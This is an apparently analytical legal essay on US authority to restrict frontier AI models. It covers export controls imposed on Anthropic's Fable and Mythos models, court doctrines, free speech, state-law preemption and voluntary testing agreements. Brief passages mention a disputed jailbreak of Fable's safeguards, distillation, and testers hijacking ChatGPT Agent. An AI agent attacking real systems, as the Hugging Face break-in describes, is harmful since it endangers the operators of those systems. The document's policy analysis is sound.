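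The exception is an awkward fit even for Fable. Anthropic let the public use the model but kept the weights and code on its own servers, so it had published neither in the ordinary sense. The department could say so, but it would then have trouble arguing that each user had received the model's technology. If using Fable over the internet does give people its technology, Anthropic had given it to anyone who signed up, which looks a lot like publishing it. Anthropic would have a similar problem, since its best argument that access is not an export undermines its claim to the exception.

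### Whether remote access is an export

The hardest part of the department's case is showing that Anthropic exported anything to an ordinary user. Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review essay both treat the model's weights as technology, or probably technology, so giving a foreign employee direct access to them would be a deemed export. But when a customer sends a request, Anthropic's computers run the model and return an answer without revealing the weights.

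Since 2016, the regulations have counted something as a "release" only if it reveals the controlled information to the foreign person. *Commerce and State Departments Revise Technology Export Definitions*, by the law firm Hughes Hubbard, explains that a brief look at an item, or theoretical or potential access to it, is not necessarily a release. Chatting with Fable shows someone what it can do but reveals hardly anything about how Anthropic built it.

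The Bureau of Industry and Security's treatment of cloud computing, in which customers use a provider's computers over the internet, supports the same conclusion. In 2009 it decided that selling computing capacity is a service outside the regulations, because the provider ships no product, software or technology to the customer. It restated that reasoning in a later opinion on cloud software. In another opinion, it found that cloud providers need no deemed-export licence for foreign administrators who maintain their systems, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013).

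The department could argue that these opinions don't apply to Anthropic's service. A customer who rents an empty server supplies the software and does the work, whereas Anthropic supplies a model that can find security flaws for its customers. That difference is a good reason for Congress to treat the two services differently, but it doesn't show that the model's technology has passed to the customer.

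Another possible argument relies on distillation, where a developer asks a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train its own model. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough answers let a rival reproduce many of a model's abilities, access to the model might amount to a gradual release of the technology.

The Harvard Law Review essay replies with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and then convert it into object code, which computers run. The deemed-export rule covers source code but expressly excludes object code, even though skilled engineers can partly reconstruct source code from object code. If that laborious reconstruction doesn't make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should make a chatbot's answers a controlled release. Distillation also has little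 to do with the events of June, because it is a risk with any capable model that the public can use, whether or not anyone has found a jailbreak.

### Whether the answers are technology

Rozenshtein offers a theory that avoids the problem of release. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and they already control some software and equipment for cyberattacks. If Fable told a foreign user how to build a controlled hacking tool, the answer could count as technology, and Anthropic would clearly have sent it to the user.

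This is the government's most promising theory, but it supports a narrower order than the one Lutnick issued. Most of Fable's answers have nothing to do with hacking tools. The letter restricted the models without specifying particular kinds of answers or which controlled items they might help someone build. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that Fable's future answers did not exist yet, so the department would again be relying on potential access.

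Rozenshtein accepts that the department would need to justify a ban on all foreign access as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop the dangerous answers. The ban's legality would then depend on the disputed facts about the jailbreak. A judge who believed Sacks might allow the ban, while one who believed Anthropic would probably find it far too broad.

Three days after the letter, before he could read it, Rozenshtein called its legal basis plausible compared with the Pentagon's attempt to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also doubted that remote use of a model is an export. The House had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which he takes as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover it. The Harvard Law Review essay, written with access to the letter, calls the authority "novel and uncertain". The two views differ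 less than these descriptions suggest, but the essay's doubts deserve more weight because the text of the letter made the legal case harder to defend.

A narrower order would have been easier to defend in court. The department could have controlled only the weights, answers that help build specified hacking tools, or sales to the countries listed in section 744.22. But officials wanted Fable off the market until the flaw was fixed, and Anthropic could probably have complied with any of these narrower controls while keeping Fable available to most of its customers.

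### Oversight by Congress and the courts

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"*, 2026). They asked for the factual basis for finding a risk of military-intelligence use, and whether the department had followed the identification process in section 4817. They also asked whether officials had tested other models against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted. If the department had imposed the controls through a published rule, it would normally have answered most of these questions before the rule took effect.

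The members asked for a reply by 26 June, the day Lutnick partly eased the controls. In July the House Foreign Affairs Committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, at a budget hearing described by S&P Global (2026). Kessler would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the letter. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk, which he attributed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

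Kessler also told the committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. He said the State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences but need not sign off on an "is informed" letter. He may well be right about a letter under section 744.22, but this is a poor answer for section 4817, under which several departments are supposed to help identify the technology before the secretary controls it. In an interagency review, other departments might also have asked early on whether Anthropic could obey the order without shutting down both models.

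Legion LegalTech brought the only lawsuit known to have challenged the order, and the case ended without a ruling. Legion is an American company, but its developers include Canadians working from Canada. It sued in Washington on 23 June and described its losses as "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion argued the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act. Legion also argued that Fable and its answers were informational materials.

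The company dropped the case soon after the controls ended, as Sawicki (2026) reports in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. Anthropic had the most at stake and was better placed to sue, but it negotiated instead and publicly thanked the administration for working to resolve the matter quickly. Negotiating was probably sensible for a company that wanted its products back within weeks, but it also meant that the department never had to defend its reading of the law before a judge.

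Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, had said he sued because the government could do the same to another company, such as OpenAI. Kessler's testimony suggests Rothrock was right to worry. Ami Bera, a Democratic member, asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward when the executive order of 2 June makes sharing models before release voluntary. Kessler answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's process. He expected the government to write more rules on releasing frontier models, but did not promise to stop using letters in the meantime. A developer can still decline to share its model, but it now risks a letter that could take its product off the market in an evening.

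## Legal limits on acting without a new statute

No court ruled on the June 2026 letter, but a permanent rule for the whole industry would almost certainly end up in court. Suppose the Commerce Department requires a government licence to release a frontier model, whether over the internet or by publishing its weights. It cites the president's power under the Defense Production Act to allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. A developer with a model ready to sell then sues.

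The developer could challenge the licence on several grounds, including the limits of presidential power and its own right to free speech. Its chances would depend partly on which old law the department had relied on.

### Presidential power

The leading case on presidents who act without Congress is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), which arose during the Korean War. In April 1952, hours before a national steel strike, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running, arguing that a stoppage would endanger American troops. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Court ruled against him six to three.

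The majority held that the power to issue such an order had to come from a statute or from the Constitution. Truman did not claim that a statute gave him this power. The Defense Production Act contained a procedure for taking property, but his lawyers called it "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. In 1947 Congress had considered and rejected letting the government seize plants in labour disputes.

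Robert Jackson, who had approved Roosevelt's destroyer exchange as attorney general, was by then a justice. Jackson, in his *Youngstown* opinion, agreed with the result but gave his own reasons, which later judges have relied on more than the majority's. He sorted presidential actions into three groups:

- If Congress has authorised the action, expressly or by implication, the president's power is at its greatest.
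- If Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden it, the president must rely on his own powers, in a "zone of twilight" where events may matter more than legal theory.
- If the action goes against the will of Congress, the president wins only if the Constitution puts the subject beyond Congress's control.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last group because Congress had provided other procedures and Truman had ignored them. The government's lawyers cited Roosevelt's seizure of an aircraft factory in 1941, which Jackson had defended at the time. He replied that a judge can't accept one side's press statements as legal authority, even if he made them himself as its advocate.

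The AI licence would start in the first group because the department cites a statute. If a judge decided that the statute didn't cover it, the president would have to rely on his own constitutional powers, which don't clearly let him decide what software a private company may sell. The government could still argue for the second group, because Congress has neither created nor forbidden a licensing scheme for AI. Pending bills such as the FRONTIER Act are weak evidence either way, since bills fail for many reasons. The developer would have a better argument if the department had skipped a procedure that Congress required, as it may have done with the June letter.

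The developer could also cite the administration's own executive order of 2 June, which states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026). This would embarrass the department but probably not decide the case, because the clause limits only that section of the order and a president can revoke the order.

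A district judge blocked the steel seizure after 22 days, though an appeals court suspended that ruling the same day. The ruling was quick for a court, but the June export controls lasted only 18 days.

### The major questions doctrine

The developer's best argument about the Defense Production Act would be the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic or political significance must show that Congress clearly authorised that power. A possible reading of vague words is not enough. The Supreme Court developed the doctrine in cases where agencies had claimed large new powers under old laws.

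| Case | What the agency tried to do | The older law |
|---|---|---|
| *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000) | Regulate cigarettes | A 1938 law on drugs and medical devices |
| *Alabama Association of Realtors v. HHS* (2021) | Halt evictions in most of the country during the coronavirus pandemic | A 1944 law on stopping the spread of disease, which mentions measures such as fumigation |
| *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022) | Require vaccination or regular tests for 84 million workers | A 1970 law on "safe and healthful working conditions" |
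| *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) | Move electricity generation away from coal | A Clean Air Act provision on the "best system of emission reduction" |

The agencies lost all four cases, though the wording of the law arguably covered each measure. In the tobacco case, the FDA had told Congress for decades that it had no power over cigarettes, and Congress had passed separate tobacco laws on that understanding. The 1938 law would also have obliged the FDA to ban cigarettes if it found them unsafe, and Congress plainly didn't want a ban. The eviction case depended more on the other measures named in the statute, such as killing pests and disinfecting buildings. Those measures stop disease directly, while halting evictions affects it only by keeping people from moving in together.

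In the vaccine case, the majority distinguished dangers of the workplace from dangers people face everywhere. A developer could similarly argue that criminal misuse of a chatbot is a matter of general public safety, not national defence. The department could fairly point out that Congress has widened the Act's definition of national defence. LawAI notes that the committee coordinating the Act's use lists terrorism and cyberattacks among the dangers for which officials may use the allocation power.

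*West Virginia* is the precedent that most threatens the licence. Brookings' *The Supreme Court's Major Questions Doctrine and AI Regulation* explains that the Clean Air Act told the EPA to identify the best system of reducing emissions from power plants, and the agency took this to include shifting generation to other kinds of plant. The majority thought it unlikely that Congress had placed so large a decision in a provision the EPA had seldom used, and noted that Congress had repeatedly declined to enact similar schemes. Similarly, when LawAI wrote in 2024, no president had used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, and using it to license AI would have been unprecedented.

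A court would probably treat the department's licence as a major question because it would determine which models hundreds of millions of people could use. The department could argue that the licence would bind only a few companies, but judges also consider wider effects. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, favour government approval of model releases but agree with LawAI that full licensing would need a new statute.

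### The tariff ruling

In 2025 Trump imposed tariffs on goods from almost every country under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president "regulate" imports in an emergency. On 20 February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the Act does not authorise tariffs. The majority reasoned that a tariff is a tax, and the government could not identify any other statute in which the power to regulate included the power to tax.

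The six justices who ruled against Trump split evenly over the major questions doctrine. Chief Justice John Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett applied it. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought the ordinary meaning of the words was enough. Brett Kavanaugh dissented with Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, arguing that the Act clearly allowed tariffs and that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs statutes. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) notes that only the reasoning about the text had a majority, so the passages on the doctrine do not bind other courts.

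The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) finds the doctrine more tenuous after this ruling, and Lawfare expects its effects to take years to become clear. The split would still do little to help the department. The three dissenters accept the doctrine in domestic cases, as they showed in 2022, so six justices might apply it to a licence for domestic releases. Kagan and Sotomayor would be the most likely to uphold the licence, since they dissented in the eviction, vaccine and power plant cases, but even they would need to find that the Act's text grants the power.

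Gorsuch and Barrett also disagree about what the doctrine is. Gorsuch treats it as a rule that protects Congress by requiring a clear statement, while Barrett treats it as part of reading any text sensibly in context. In a close case, where the allocation power most naturally covered the licence but did not do so expressly, Barrett might uphold the licence and Gorsuch might not.

Roberts rejected the government's argument that emergency statutes should be exempt from the doctrine. He quoted Jackson's warning in the steel case that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies", and noted that dozens of emergencies declared under the Act are still in force, including the first, from the Iranian hostage crisis more than forty years ago. The department therefore could not avoid the doctrine just by calling AI an emergency.

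A licence for foreign transactions would have a better chance. Roberts rejected a foreign affairs exemption for tariffs because the Constitution gives Congress alone the power to impose them in peacetime, but he left the question open for other powers. The emergency powers act also expressly lets a president act through "instructions, licenses, or otherwise". So the tariff ruling doesn't stop a president from licensing some dealings with foreigners, but it makes it harder to use that power to control sales between Americans.

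Trump's tariffs stayed in force for about a year before he lost in court, and the government collected more than $200 billion from them, according to The Regulatory Review. He then announced new tariffs under a 1974 law that caps them at 15% and 150 days. If the Commerce Department lost in court, it might likewise turn to a narrower law.

E&E News' *Supreme Court wields doctrine that killed Obama climate rule against Trump tariffs* reports Gorsuch's warning that a ruling for Trump could have let a future Democratic president put tariffs on petrol cars to fight climate change. The same concern about broad uses of existing laws applies to AI. Hegseth, for example, threatened to use the Defense Production Act to remove Claude's restrictions.

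### Interpretation and delegation

Before 2024, the department could have expected courts to give some deference to its reading of the Defense Production Act. Under *Chevron* (1984), judges accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable, even if they would have read it differently. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still find an agency's view persuasive, and its findings of fact still carry weight.

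After *Loper Bright*, judges decide whether selling access to a model counts as a "service" the president can allocate, even though the department's engineers may know far more about AI. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* lists the major questions doctrine and the end of *Chevron* among the obstacles to keeping definitions of frontier models up to date. If the department changed its definition whenever developers found a new way to improve models, each change could lead to a new argument about what Congress had allowed.

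*Loper Bright* still allows Congress to give an official discretion expressly. Congress did so with the allocation power, which the president may use as he considers necessary or appropriate. A judge would then ask whether the licence stayed within the limits of that discretion. The judge would also consider the major questions doctrine, because a power to allocate chips does not obviously include a power to decide who may publish a model.

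The more broadly the department reads the Act, the more vulnerable it is to the objection that Congress can't give away its power to make law. The Supreme Court requires Congress to give officials an "intelligible principle" to follow, and it last struck down statutes for lacking one in 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) it upheld, by six votes to three, a fund that collects money from telephone companies to support service in rural and poor areas. The majority found that the law gave enough guidance on what the fund was for and how much money it could raise.

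After that ruling, the developer is unlikely to get the Defense Production Act struck down. The developer could still use the argument to seek a narrower reading of the Act, because a licence with no standard for granting or refusing it would be hard to reconcile with the guidance the Court found in 2025. Kavanaugh's separate opinion in that case favoured giving presidents more latitude in national security and foreign affairs.

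Handing the task to a private body would not avoid these problems. Some people want a body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a legal group that objects to the idea on constitutional grounds, describes a proposal under which companies would submit models for examination before release and monitoring afterwards. Membership would be compulsory and the body's rules would have the force of law. Only Congress could impose these requirements, and it would probably also have to keep a government agency in charge of the body.

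### Proving the danger

Even if the department persuaded a judge that it had the power, it would still have to defend its reasons. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Reagan administration had cancelled a rule requiring cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. Carmakers planned to fit belts that drivers could easily detach, so the agency concluded that the rule might save few lives. The Supreme Court unanimously sent the decision back because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone. An agency must look at the relevant evidence and explain how its decision follows from it.

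*State Farm* doesn't require certainty, but it would make a blanket licence harder to defend than a narrow one. The department would need to explain why it hadn't chosen a reporting rule or safeguards for particular capabilities. It would also need to answer Anthropic's June objection that attackers could get the same help from other models. If foreign developers had published models of similar ability, it would have to show that licensing American ones would still make people safer.

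A case about benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia, shows how much evidence a court may demand. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Its evidence of leukaemia came mainly from workers exposed to much more than the old limit, and it assumed that any exposure carried some risk. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down the new limit by five votes to four. Four of the five justices in the majority held that OSHA first had to find that the existing limit left workers with a significant risk.

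As a rough guide, those four justices said that a one in a billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water would plainly not be significant, while a one in a thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol fumes might well be. They didn't require exact figures, and they let OSHA err on the side of caution if reputable scientists supported its assumptions. OSHA then did the calculations and adopted the limit of 1 part per million in 1987.

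The benzene ruling and the earlier appeals court ruling on leaded petrol, *Ethyl*, each interpreted a particular statute, and the wording in *Ethyl* allowed more precaution. The Defense Production Act does not contain OSHA's legal test, but a judge assessing whether the licence was reasonable would probably ask similar questions, and the department's evidence would be mostly tests and forecasts.

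For example, suppose experts see a 50% chance that a worrying test result reflects what a model can do in practice, a 20% chance that criminals would then get past the safeguards, and a 10% chance that those criminals would cause a disaster. Multiplying these figures gives a 1% chance of disaster. If each figure could be half or twice as large, the result could range from about 0.1% to 8%.

Even the lowest of these answers is about one in a thousand, and the loss would be far greater than one life. The department's main problem is therefore the lack of data behind the estimates, not the size of the risk. OSHA could study workers who had breathed benzene, but nobody can check the 20% or the 10% against past AI catastrophes. The developer could hire equally qualified experts who put each figure ten times lower, and a judge would have no data for choosing between the two sets of estimates.

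The department would do better to rely on what it can demonstrate. If a model repeatedly broke into realistic copies of hospital networks, that would be good evidence of a danger to hospitals, and the break-in at Hugging Face shows that agents can attack real systems. Neither proves that every frontier model needs a licence. The evidence would fit much better with a rule that applied only to models shown in tests to be able to break into well-defended networks.

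### Deference on national security

Courts are more willing to accept forecasts when officials are protecting national security, but judges still blocked Trump's 2020 ban on TikTok. Congress later passed a statute requiring the app's Chinese owner to sell it or see it banned in the United States, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld that law in January 2025. The government had no public proof that China had used TikTok to spy on ordinary Americans, but the justices accepted Congress's judgment that China could do so.

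The justices deferred to a prediction about danger, but Congress had already settled whether the government had the power to act. In the tariff case, the majority did not second-guess Trump's claim that drug trafficking was an emergency, but he lost because he lacked the power to impose the tariffs. An AI licence could also fail for lack of legal power, even if every judge believed the department's warnings.

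Another advantage of basing the licence on export law is that courts would scrutinise the department's evidence much less. The 2018 export act exempts most decisions under it from the general statute on how agencies must act, including the part that lets judges strike down arbitrary decisions. A company could still argue that the department exceeded its legal authority or violated the Constitution, but it would struggle to bring a claim like the one in *State Farm*. However, the department would have to prove that each release was an export.

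This freedom from review is partly sensible, because officials may have intelligence they can't publish, and a mistake could help an enemy. But it can also easily hide weak reasoning, as the June controls show, because neither the public nor Anthropic saw a written account of the evidence. Judges can read classified evidence in private, so secrecy needn't stop them from checking the government's reasons.

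### Code and free speech

The First Amendment stops the government from restricting speech without a strong reason. Judges are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which require people to get permission before they speak. Whether a licence requirement for releasing AI models is a prior restraint depends on whether releasing a model counts as speech.

The closest precedent also involved export controls. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with an explanatory paper. The government treated strong encryption as a weapon and told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, and a district judge agreed that source code is speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled for him two to one. It objected that officials had almost unlimited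 discretion, no firm deadline, and no duty to defend a refusal in court.

The ruling never became settled law. The full appeals court agreed to rehear the case, which cancelled the panel's decision, and the government relaxed its rules in 2000 before the case was decided. The panel had also limited its reasoning to source code, which programmers read and discuss. Other courts have since considered what a program does. In 2001, for example, a federal appeals court in New York accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but still upheld a ban on posting it because the ban was aimed at the program's function.

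Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model but not its weights. This seems the most likely result, because nobody reads weights to learn what another person thinks. A developer could argue that it chose the training data and shaped the model's character, so the weights reflect its editorial decisions. That argument fits the model's answers better than its weights, which are billions of numbers.

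On a model's output, Mark and Scher expect courts to protect people who use the model as a writing tool, without giving the model rights of its own. The law is still unsettled. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

Courts could uphold the licence even if it did restrict speech. Mark and Scher distinguish a classic prior restraint, such as an order not to publish a document, from an administrative one, in which an official reviews material under a fixed procedure. Courts nearly always reject classic restraints, but they may accept administrative ones that have the safeguards the Supreme Court set out in a 1965 film censorship case. The official must decide within a short, fixed time, and the applicant must be able to get a prompt decision from a judge.

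A licence based on a model's ability to help build weapons would also be easier to defend than one based on the opinions in its output. The Center for American Progress fears that officials could secretly demand changes to what a model says as a condition of release. Published criteria would make this harder and help the government show a judge that it hadn't made such demands.

Rules on research are harder to defend legally. Mark and Scher also consider classifying dangerous AI research, as the Atomic Energy Act did for nuclear research. A ban on publishing a scientific paper would be a clear case of prior restraint, and the government would have to show that publication threatened direct, immediate and irreparable harm. A forecast that the paper might speed up a dangerous technology several years later would be very unlikely to meet that test.

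### Notice and a hearing

The Constitution also bars the government from taking someone's liberty or property without due process of law, which usually means notice of the reasons and a chance to reply. The amount of process depends on what the person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is, and how urgently the government needs to act. In an emergency, the government can sometimes act first and hold the hearing soon afterwards.

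Mark and Scher consider this a minor obstacle for a licensing scheme, but they advise regulators to define when a developer becomes entitled to release a model. A company applying for its first licence may have no entitlement yet. A company already selling its model has a stronger claim because it could lose customers and contracts. The hypothetical department could reduce its legal risk by applying the licence only to future models, but the licence would then not cover any dangerous model already on the market.

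Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic in August partly because the Pentagon had given the company no chance to respond, which shows that the requirement matters in practice. A short hearing, with a judge reviewing any secret evidence, would delay the department by a few days. In most cases the delay is worth it to find out whether a test was wrong or the company has already fixed the flaw.

### Overriding state AI laws

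The same limits apply when officials want fewer rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a budget bill provision that would have threatened states' broadband money to press them to stop regulating AI. Executive Order 14365, issued that December against state AI laws, tried to achieve by executive action what Congress had refused to do. It made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some funds from the same broadband programme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

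This resembles the steel case, in which the majority relied partly on an amendment that Congress had rejected. The comparison isn't exact, because a Senate vote to drop a provision doesn't forbid anything, and agencies may have some discretion over the money under existing law. But the states could argue that a president can't attach a condition to federal money when Congress has rejected that condition. The order's Justice Department task force has a stronger legal basis, since anyone may ask a court to decide whether a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute.

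The order also told the FTC to explain within 90 days when its old ban on deceptive practices overrides state AI laws. The agency missed the deadline by more than three months. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, notes that the proposed statement came out just before a holiday weekend, on 1 July. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) describes its theory, which runs roughly like this:

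1. Users expect an AI system to pursue the aims they give it, such as an accurate answer.
2. A company that secretly steers the answers towards another aim deceives them, which violates section 5 of the FTC Act.
3. Some state laws force companies to alter accurate answers.
4. A company can't obey both laws, so the federal one overrides the state one.

The FTC (2026) cited Colorado's AI Act, a 2024 law against discrimination by automated systems, as an example of a law that would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal scheme. But Colorado had already replaced that law in May with a milder one based mainly on notices to consumers, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and by Elon Musk's company xAI. The lawsuits may have contributed to the change, so federal pressure could have succeeded without a court upholding the legal theory.

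The theory's weakest step is the claim that companies can't obey both laws. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* finds a way to obey both in the FTC's proposed statement itself. A company could tell users clearly and prominently that it designed the system to put compliance with state law ahead of the accuracy they might expect. If that notice prevents deception, the two laws don't conflict.

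Opponents also doubt that the FTC has the power it claims. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, told the agency that obeying a consumer protection law is not a deceptive practice.

 

EPIC (2026) added that the FTC has no authority to override state laws. *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited* (Jung, 2026) had made a similar point in February. A policy statement describes how an agency intends to enforce a law. It doesn't have the force of a regulation, so by itself it can't displace a state statute. Under *Loper Bright*, judges also wouldn't have to defer to the FTC's reading of section 5.

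MBHB's *Constitutional Collision* applies the major questions doctrine to this kind of claim. A court may doubt that when Congress created the FTC in 1914, it gave the agency power to override state laws on technology developed in the past year. The same objection applies about as strongly to the hypothetical licence.

The proposal also raises a free speech problem. In comments published by EFF (2026), three civil liberties and consumer groups argued that the FTC would become the judge of which AI answers are accurate enough, and that its vague standard would let officials pressure developers informally. Miller and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC proposal to preempt state AI laws raises First Amendment concerns*, report that even some people who want federal law to override state law share this concern or doubt the proposal would work. A company that lies about its product has little First Amendment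 protection, so the FTC could still punish a plainly false claim of neutrality, but deciding whether an answer about a disputed political subject is "accurate" is much riskier.

Congress could settle most of this by statute. The version of the FRONTIER Act that its Democratic co-author described in November would set a minimum standard and leave stronger state laws in force. As of late November 2026, neither the Justice Department's task force nor the FTC's theory had led to a court ruling that federal law overrides a state AI law.

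### Which licences would probably survive

No court has ruled on a licence for frontier models, so any prediction of how one would rule is a matter of judgement. The outcome would depend on who brings the case and how carefully officials write the rule.

| Version of the licence | Legal basis | Probable result (a judgement) |
|---|---|---|
| Every frontier model, on the president's order alone | The president's own powers | Struck down |
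| Every frontier model, before any release | Defense Production Act, allocation power | Struck down |
| Any use of a hosted model by a foreigner | Export law | Uncertain, but more likely struck down |
| Sending the unpublished weights of a model with a tested dangerous capability abroad | Export law | Upheld |
| Models that the government itself buys | Contract terms | Upheld |

The broad licence under the Defense Production Act would probably fail because of its scope. Even a judge who accepted that AI is dangerous would want clearer authority from Congress before letting one department control every release. Removing low-risk models from the rule would improve the department's evidence, but the department would still be using a law about production to stop a company from selling a finished product.

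The export licence for unpublished weights has much better legal prospects. Weights are the kind of technology that export law covers, sending them abroad is an export in the ordinary sense, and officials can cite a tested capability as their reason for the control. Officials should still use the identification process that Congress laid down, set a deadline for decisions and let the company reply. The licence wouldn't cover sales within the United States, so it wouldn't protect Americans from a dangerous model that an American company released at home.

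A contract clause could cover domestic releases if it applied to everything a supplier sells, but it would be harder to defend the less it related to what the government was buying. The clause is safest when it requires tests of the model that an agency will use.

A new statute would answer the objections about authority, and a court would probably accept the licence Mark and Scher have in mind. They expect slow agency rulemaking to be the largest remaining obstacle, since a rule that takes a year to write may describe models that nobody uses any more. The free speech and due process objections would also remain. To meet them, Congress would need to require published criteria, a short deadline for each decision and a quick appeal to a judge.

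## Agreements and pressure in place of binding rules

Until Congress passes a statute of that kind, officials who want a developer to test a model or delay its release mostly have to ask. When a developer agrees, the government gets information about its models and some influence over how it releases them. The developer gets help from government security experts, a public endorsement and a say in rules that might later bind it.

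Companies may also cooperate out of fear. Suppose a month's delay would cost a developer $50 million and a forced withdrawal of its model would cost $500 million. The developer is better off accepting the delay if it thinks refusing would raise the chance of a forced withdrawal by more than ten percentage points. This holds even if the withdrawal order would be unlawful, because the company would lose much of the money before a court ruled.

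### The commitments of July 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to have people try to misuse their models before release, to protect unreleased weights from theft, and to publish reports on what their models could and could not do. The commitments covered only models more capable than those already on the market and carried no penalties. The Biden-Harris Administration's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* presented them as a first step towards an executive order and legislation. Nine more companies had signed by the summer of 2024.

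In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen companies against a detailed rubric, using only what the companies had disclosed publicly. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

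A zero here doesn't prove that a company left its weights unprotected. Companies have good reason not to describe their security in public, and undisclosed measures earned no credit under the rubric. But the commitments gave outsiders no other way to check, so a company that kept its protections secret got the same score as one that had none.

### Testing agreements

The government can test a model itself if the company gives it access. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that houses its AI testing body. Their purpose, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), was to give the institute access to major new models "prior to and following their public release". The UK's AI Security Institute has similar access.

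Such tests can also help the company, which gets free expert testing and has good reason to act on the findings. In 2025 government testers found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. By combining the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, the testers could take control of it about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

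The incentives are weaker when a finding would delay a profitable release. The agreements gave the testers access but no power to stop a launch. The Congressional Research Service adds that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover every frontier developer.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump planned to sign an order on AI security on 21 May 2026 but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) describes the order he signed on 2 June as a scaled-back version. In *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026), Cameron describes even this version as a major change from the administration's earlier hands-off approach and traces the abandoned draft partly to the release of Anthropic's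 Mythos.

The order's text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), in the Federal Register, told officials to design a voluntary process within 60 days. It has three parts:

1. A developer can ask whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides this after consulting other officials. The decision rests on a classified set of tests of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber work.
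2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can use it to strengthen critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

The 30-day period therefore comes before the release to partners, and the public may have to wait longer. The tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the process.

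In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray calls the order voluntary in form but points to the government machinery it sets up. Participating developers get closer cooperation with security agencies, but the Congressional Research Service expects them to face harder questions about their training data and test results. The Service also warns that federal computers holding sensitive details of many models would be an attractive target for attackers.

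The order does not let reviewers block a release. If they found a serious danger on the 29th day, they could only try to persuade the company or look for a power in some other law. The order neither authorises nor forbids mandatory licensing, and section 5 leaves agencies' existing legal powers untouched. The Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic ten days later.

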